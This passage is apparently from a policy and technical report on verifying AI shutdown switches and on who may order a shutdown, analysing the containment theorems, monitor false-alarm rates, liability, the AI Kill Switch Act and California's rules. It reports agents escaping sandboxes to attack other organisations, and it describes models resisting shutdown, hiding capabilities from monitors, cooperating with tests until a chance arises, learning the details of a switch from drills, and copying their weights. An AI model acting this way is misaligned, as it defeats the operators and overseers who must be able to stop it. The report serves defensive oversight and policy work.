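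This testing is dangerous because the testers deliberately make a model that resists its operator. They should run it on separate hardware with dummy credentials and no outside connection, and keep a manual power cut-off that is not part of the test. They should also check the isolation before they start the model, to avoid repeating Anthropic's accidental intrusions. Afterwards, they have to delete the weights or guard them, since a thief would otherwise get a model already trained to resist.

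A small model is easier to contain, but stopping it is only weak evidence that the mechanism would stop a larger one. Testing a model as capable as the system in the profile would give stronger evidence, but if the mechanism failed, the testers would have to rely on the isolation. It seems best to start with a weak model and move to a stronger one only when the isolation would hold even if the mechanism did nothing.

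Even a strong model may resist only in the ways its trainers rewarded. A system that came to resist for reasons of its own might behave quite differently, for example by cooperating with every test until it had a better opportunity to resist. Passing the test therefore rules out only some ways of defeating the switch, and the operator should record which ones the model tried.

### When a pass expires

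Suppose a switch passes 300 trials against a model that cannot find a flaw in the control software. If the next model can find the flaw, the success rate of resistance could jump from zero to nearly 100%, with no warning from the earlier trials. Benchmark performance often improves gradually, but resistance can start succeeding suddenly because it depends on whether the model has a working way around the switch.

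Passing a test against a stronger AI system is more useful, because the result should normally apply to a weaker one too. But AI systems' skills are uneven, so the tested system must be at least as strong as the other in every capability that matters.

If the tests assumed a system m times as capable as the current one, and capability doubles every d months, they cover

d × log₂(m) months

For example, suppose the tests assumed four times the current capability. That is two doublings, so if capability doubles every four months, the result expires after eight months. The eight months start when somebody measures the current capability, not when the tests finish. If measurement takes two weeks and the exercises take another ten, about five months remain when the exercises end.

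The doubling time has to be recent. METR (2026) based its seven-month doubling time for time horizons on data from 2019 to 2025. An operator who used that figure would expect the same tests to last 14 months, which is probably now too long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR finding from November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to three times. If doubling times shortened in proportion, a result that should have lasted eight months at the old rate would last about four, with a range of 2.7 to 6.2 months, and a cautious operator would plan for 2.7.

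Outsiders can't fully check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Time horizons are also an imperfect measure for this purpose. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they provide little evidence of whether a model could persuade an employee or rent a server. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. In its January update, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its published figures cover only public models, while a company may be running a stronger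 one internally.

An operator should therefore retest by the calculated date at the latest. A new model, new tools or a change to the network should invalidate the old result immediately, even if that date is months away. The operator can save time by repeating only the parts of the test that the change affects, but a more capable model may affect all of them.

### What the tests teach the system

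Rausand and Lundteigen list extra wear and possible new causes of failure among the drawbacks of partial-stroke tests on industrial valves. Testing an AI shutdown mechanism carries a different risk, because the AI can learn from the tests how the mechanism works.

An agent with memory could learn from repeated drills how long staff take to respond and which connection they cut first. It could also read the plan, the logs or the messages in which staff discuss the results. Even an agent without memory of earlier tasks might have learned about the mechanism from documents in its training data. If drills interrupt some tasks during training and the agent is rewarded only for finishing tasks, training may also encourage it to resist by delaying the interruption.

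Operators can keep test records on computers that no agent can read, exclude the records from training data, and use fresh copies of the model in each trial. They can also hold back some test conditions, so that a model that has learned to pass the familiar tests still faces new ones. These measures may keep a capable system from learning the location of the breaker or the time of the shift change, though it could still work out the general idea of a power cut.

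Secrecy has a drawback too, because outsiders can't find mistakes in a mechanism they know nothing about. The NRC publicly describes how force-on-force exercises work but keeps the details of the inspections confidential. An AI company could similarly publish how many drills it ran, how many failed and how long the shutdowns took, without publishing the steps.

The company can also measure how much its shutdown plan depends on secrecy by giving the plan to one exercise team and withholding it from another. If the first team wins 40% of the time and the second 5%, most of the protection depends on the system not knowing the plan. The company would be unwise to rely on secrecy for an agent with access to its documents.

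### The proof that containment is undecidable

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no test could guarantee complete containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. Their proof builds on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will eventually finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can answer it correctly for every program and input.

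The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a procedure could always determine whether a program would harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then harms people. Because the new program harms people exactly when T finishes, we could use the procedure to determine whether T finishes. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the procedure can't exist.

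Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Since no procedure can always predict harm correctly, they conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem.

The paper's mathematics is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that the theorem is about a procedure that must work for every possible program. Engineers need to understand particular programs, and they have proved important properties of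 some, including an operating system. They might also design an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER accepts that a complex system may still be very hard to predict in practice.

The "busy beaver" problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use as an illustration, supports CSER's point. The problem is to find how much a very small program can write before it stops. It is undecidable in general, meaning that no single method can solve every case. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the paper, reported that about 40 programs with five states were still unsettled. An online collaboration nevertheless settled the five-state case in 2024.

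Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle one could check every state they can reach. But as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, a computer with just one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, far too many to check. Melo and colleagues suggest building systems that are certain to halt. A language model normally stops writing when it produces a special end marker, but nothing guarantees that it ever will, so developers impose a maximum number of steps. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs its own limit, because the loop could otherwise continue forever even though each call ends.

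A physical cut-off, like a step limit, stops harmful and harmless programs alike, so it doesn't have to predict what a program will do. It isn't containment as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, because it also blocks harmless actions, but an operator may gladly accept blocking them in an emergency. Whether the cut-off works depends on factors the theorem doesn't cover, such as whether the system can reach the breaker or already has a copy elsewhere.

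The theorem is more relevant to deciding when to use the switch. It rules out a general monitor that stops every harmful program and never stops a harmless one. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. An operator therefore has to choose how many false alarms to tolerate to miss fewer real emergencies, and can use drills to estimate how often both kinds of error happen.

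## Who orders a shutdown, and what the rules require

Even a shutdown switch that has passed every drill needs someone to use it. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders correctly traced an alert to the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, but on-call staff advised letting the test continue, so a faster switch would have made no difference. People hesitate because the evidence is ambiguous and stopping is expensive, and sometimes because nobody has decided who may order a shutdown.

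### When half the alarms are false

Suppose that a system does something that calls for a shutdown on one day in every 1,000. A monitor detects 99% of these events and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of ordinary days. Over 1,000 days, staff can expect 0.99 real alarms and 0.999 false ones (999 × 0.001). When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is therefore

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.999) ≈ 50%

Even a monitor that caught every real event would leave the share of alarms that are real at 50%, because the false alarms come from the 999 ordinary days. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold would raise that share to 91%. But an operator who ran the original monitor separately on each of 200 agents would get about 200 false alarms in the same 1,000 days. If there were still only one real event among all the agents, about one alarm in 200 would be real.

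With a single monitor, an alarm would sound about once every 500 days, so most staff would have little experience with alarms. The first two alarms also have a one-in-four chance of both being false, and someone who has twice shut down a major service unnecessarily will probably be slower to do it a third time.

The operator could require alarms from two monitors before anyone acts. If the monitors were equally good and their errors were independent, false alarms would almost disappear, and the pair would still detect 98% of real events. But monitors, like the layers of a shutdown mechanism, can fail together. For instance, unusual but harmless work might set off both. Waiting for the second monitor also delays the response.

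An alarm with a 50% chance of being real justifies a shutdown if the harm it would prevent is more than twice the loss from stopping. If the chance is one in 200, the harm would have to be more than 200 times the loss. Whether an operator follows this rule depends partly on who bears the losses.

### Who pays for a shutdown

Suppose shutting down a model would cost its developer $100 million in lost revenue and its customers another $200 million. A real emergency would do $1 billion of harm, mostly to other people, and the developer would have to pay for only $100 million of it. If the alarm has a 50% chance of being real, a shutdown would prevent $500 million of harm on average and cost $300 million in total, so it is worthwhile overall. But the developer would give up $100 million to avoid an average loss of $50 million, so it would do better financially by leaving the model running.

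Making the developer liable for all of the harm would reverse this, since a shutdown would then spare it an average loss of $500 million. It might become too quick to shut down, because it would still ignore the losses a shutdown causes its customers. California is trying to establish some liability of this kind. In November 2026, its attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

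Customers' losses also matter because some services can't simply stop. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent messages, a shutdown could hurt patients even when it is the right decision. In an emergency, nobody may have time to find out which services depend on the model, but an operator can do this in advance and arrange for essential ones to switch to a simpler program or to staff. An earlier version of the same model is a riskier substitute because it may share the fault. In July 2026, OpenAI eventually shut down every version in the main model's family.

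### Who may give the order

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a single large project to build human-level AI, recommends that both technical staff and leaders be able to trigger an emergency pause. It also recommends setting risk thresholds for a halt in advance and giving staff formal ways to dissent.

When more people can each order a stop alone, the system is much more likely to be stopped in a real emergency, but also more likely to be stopped by mistake. Suppose that five people can each stop the system alone, and that each has an independent 50% chance of doing so in a real emergency. The chance that at least one acts is about 97%. If only two people had the authority and both had to agree, the chance of a stop would be 25%. But if each of the five also has an independent 1% chance of stopping the system needlessly in a given month, the chance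 of at least one needless stop that month is about 5%.

Real people don't act independently, because each may assume that somebody else will act. Any of the riders who passed the stop button on the Boston escalator could have pressed it. It therefore helps to name one person on each shift who must decide, while letting the others act if that person doesn't. The rule for restarting can be stricter and require several people to agree, which would also make it harder for an AI system to persuade people to turn it back on.

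Authority to order a shutdown is much harder to settle when several organisations are involved. In July, Hugging Face could see the attack but could not stop the model behind it, while OpenAI, which could stop the model, had not connected it with the attack.

Governments could face the same problem on a larger scale. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US National Security Council's Principals Committee and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. For example, a government that blamed China might want to retaliate, while one that blamed a rogue AI might need China's help to shut down the copies running there.

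Many participants thought present capabilities would be inadequate. They said that if the attacker was a rogue AI, an effective response might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so far. Their priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. These opinions concern one invented scenario, which began after the best time for a shutdown had passed, so they are better evidence of what officials would argue about than of what would work. Still, arguing over who was responsible would take time, and a plan could shorten the argument by listing steps that make sense whoever the attacker is, such as isolating infected machines.

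Somani and colleagues, also at RAND, found that governments and developers have no common framework for analysing a loss of control, and no consensus on which capabilities could lead to one or which warning signs matter most. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They also want governments to consider mandatory incident reports, and to give developers' employees safe channels for disclosing problems. Without agreed criteria, even a person with clear authority to order a shutdown would have to decide during the emergency what counts as a loss of control.

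### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, Representative Ted Lieu's bill in the US House of Representatives, would give most of its powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would exercise them through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The bill's text is dated 13 July 2026.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It covers a company that operates such a system or builds one into its own, offers it to others, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, taking into account what the systems can do and how developers release their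 weights.

Each covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The text doesn't define "shut down", set a time limit for it, or mention copies on computers the company doesn't control. A company that could switch off its own servers in six hours might therefore comply, although a terabyte of weights can be copied elsewhere over a fast connection in 13 minutes.

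The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated steps, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power or its users' access, disabling a capability, suspending the system and shutting it down. Another option is to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The severity and urgency of the risk would determine the step. The bill directs the Secretary to consider whether a step could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it does not address the possibility that a mild step provokes resistance.

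The graduated steps would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk. An emergency order has a stricter condition, because the Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of the following would count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
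- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by obtaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

This is less restrictive than it sounds, because only one of the four requires any damage. The last is so broad that it might cover an agent that cheats on a task. But the Secretary could not order a shutdown just because a system seemed about to escape. The company could still stop the system itself, though it might have financial reasons not to.

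The bill leaves a larger gap by excluding anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Some exclusion makes sense, because otherwise a company would have to report an incident every time a model resisted shutdown in an experiment. But OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company could argue that the bill doesn't cover any of the attack. The government could reply that the test stopped being structured once the agents left their sandbox, but that question should be settled before an emergency.

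The Secretary could issue an order only to a covered company, which may not control the means of shutting the system down. If a rogue system had locked its developer out, for example, the Secretary could not use this power to order the data centre's owner to cut the electricity unless the owner was also a covered company.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". The text doesn't require the company to wait until the system has stopped before notifying users. That could be a mistake if some of the users' messages go to the agents about to be shut down. The government's audit comes after the company's confirmation, when the shutdown mechanism has already been tested in an emergency.

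The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary didn't respond within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would also have 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. This arrangement is sensible for a last resort, because a system stopped by mistake can be restarted, whereas a dangerous one could escape if the shutdown had to wait for legal argument.

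Refusing an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $20 million is about two weeks' revenue from the system. A company that earned more than about $7.3 billion a year from the system would lose more revenue each day by obeying than it would pay in penalties. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would be harder to treat as a business expense.

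The bill doesn't require companies to test their shutdown mechanisms beforehand. The Secretary could investigate whether a switch works, using subpoenas if necessary, under the bill's general investigative power. The agency would also have to publish shutdown standards within 180 days of enactment, up to three months after the rule requiring the switch. These standards could recommend tests, but they would be voluntary. A company that discovered a technical defect would have 30 days to correct it without being in violation. That gives companies a reason to look for defects, but it also means a system could keep running for a month with a broken switch.

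Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If OpenAI had faced this deadline after the alert of 27 June, its report would have been due on 12 July, a day after its agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. With a two-day deadline, the report would have been due on 29 June.

The bill has not become law. Feldgoise and colleagues still described it as a proposal on 12 November 2026, along with a Senate bill (S. 5417) and another that Representative Tom Kean introduced in the House. Any of the three that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

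### California's order and recommendations

California has come closer to requiring proof that a switch works. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. One of these was a compulsory kill switch for frontier models, the most advanced ones. An independent organisation would have to check "on an ongoing basis" that the switch works. Ongoing checks matter because a new model can invalidate an old test result.

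The order asked for advice on whether the requirement was technically feasible and likely to work, but did not itself create such a duty. Jason Goldman, one of four outside experts Newsom appointed, included "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in AI governance (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

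The recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A report by the news organisation CalMatters, carried by Lost Coast Outpost, adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. The state could step in when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. The deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

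A required demonstration is a clear improvement on the federal bill, but its value depends on what the developer must show. Switching off a cooperative chatbot would prove far less than completing a shutdown in an exercise where an opponent tries to prevent it and an outsider chose the scenario.

The demonstration's value also depends on the inspector's independence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The recommendations would let the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lacked independence or expertise. They also suggest that officials could assign auditors to companies, which would remove the main source of the pressure. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

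None of this can happen quickly, and a law requiring verified switches could take effect before anybody is qualified to verify them. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". But the executive order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for independent verification organisations.

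### The missing capability level

Newsom had rejected a similar requirement two years earlier, in SB 1047. That bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a prompt full shutdown, and to describe in advance when they would do so. The shutdown requirement would have covered only copies under the developer's control. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributes Newsom's change of mind to public alarm after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations.

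Newsom objected to applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems regardless of context when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, according to the R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction*. He also warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

The European Union's AI Act instead classifies systems by what people use them for. Systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, must let a human overseer interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings them to a safe state. This is closer to the emergency stop on a machine than to a last resort against a system that resists shutdown. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models contain no equivalent requirement.

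| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Which systems it covers | Check on the switch before an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Those developed with over $100 million of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them | None required |
| California's recommendations | Proposed | Large AI systems | The developer demonstrates a shutdown |
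| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million | Outside audits of compliance with the bill |
| EU AI Act's stop requirement | Law, with duties taking effect in stages | Systems for high-risk uses | The provider assesses the system against the Act's requirements before selling it |

SB 1047, the AI Kill Switch Act and the EU requirement don't specify what level of capability the switch must be able to stop. The EU requirement comes closest, because it requires human oversight to be proportionate to a system's autonomy as well as its risks. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would consider what systems can do when updating the list of covered technology. That could bring a small but dangerous model under the law, but it wouldn't make the required switch any stronger.

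California's order has the same gap. It applies to "frontier models", which SB 53, an existing state law, defines by the computing power used to train them. The National Law Review gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations, the same as in SB 1047, so Newsom's objection to that bill, which he vetoed, also applies to his order.

Training computation is a reasonable way to decide which companies to regulate first, but a poor guide to what a shutdown switch must withstand. Anthropic's researchers used a nine-billion-parameter model in their self-replication tests. If a developer trained a similar model on 36 trillion tokens, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one-fiftieth of California's threshold. Such a model might be able to spread across household devices, yet none of these laws would require a switch for it. A developer could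 also replace a model above the threshold with a much more capable one, and the legal description of the switch would stay the same.
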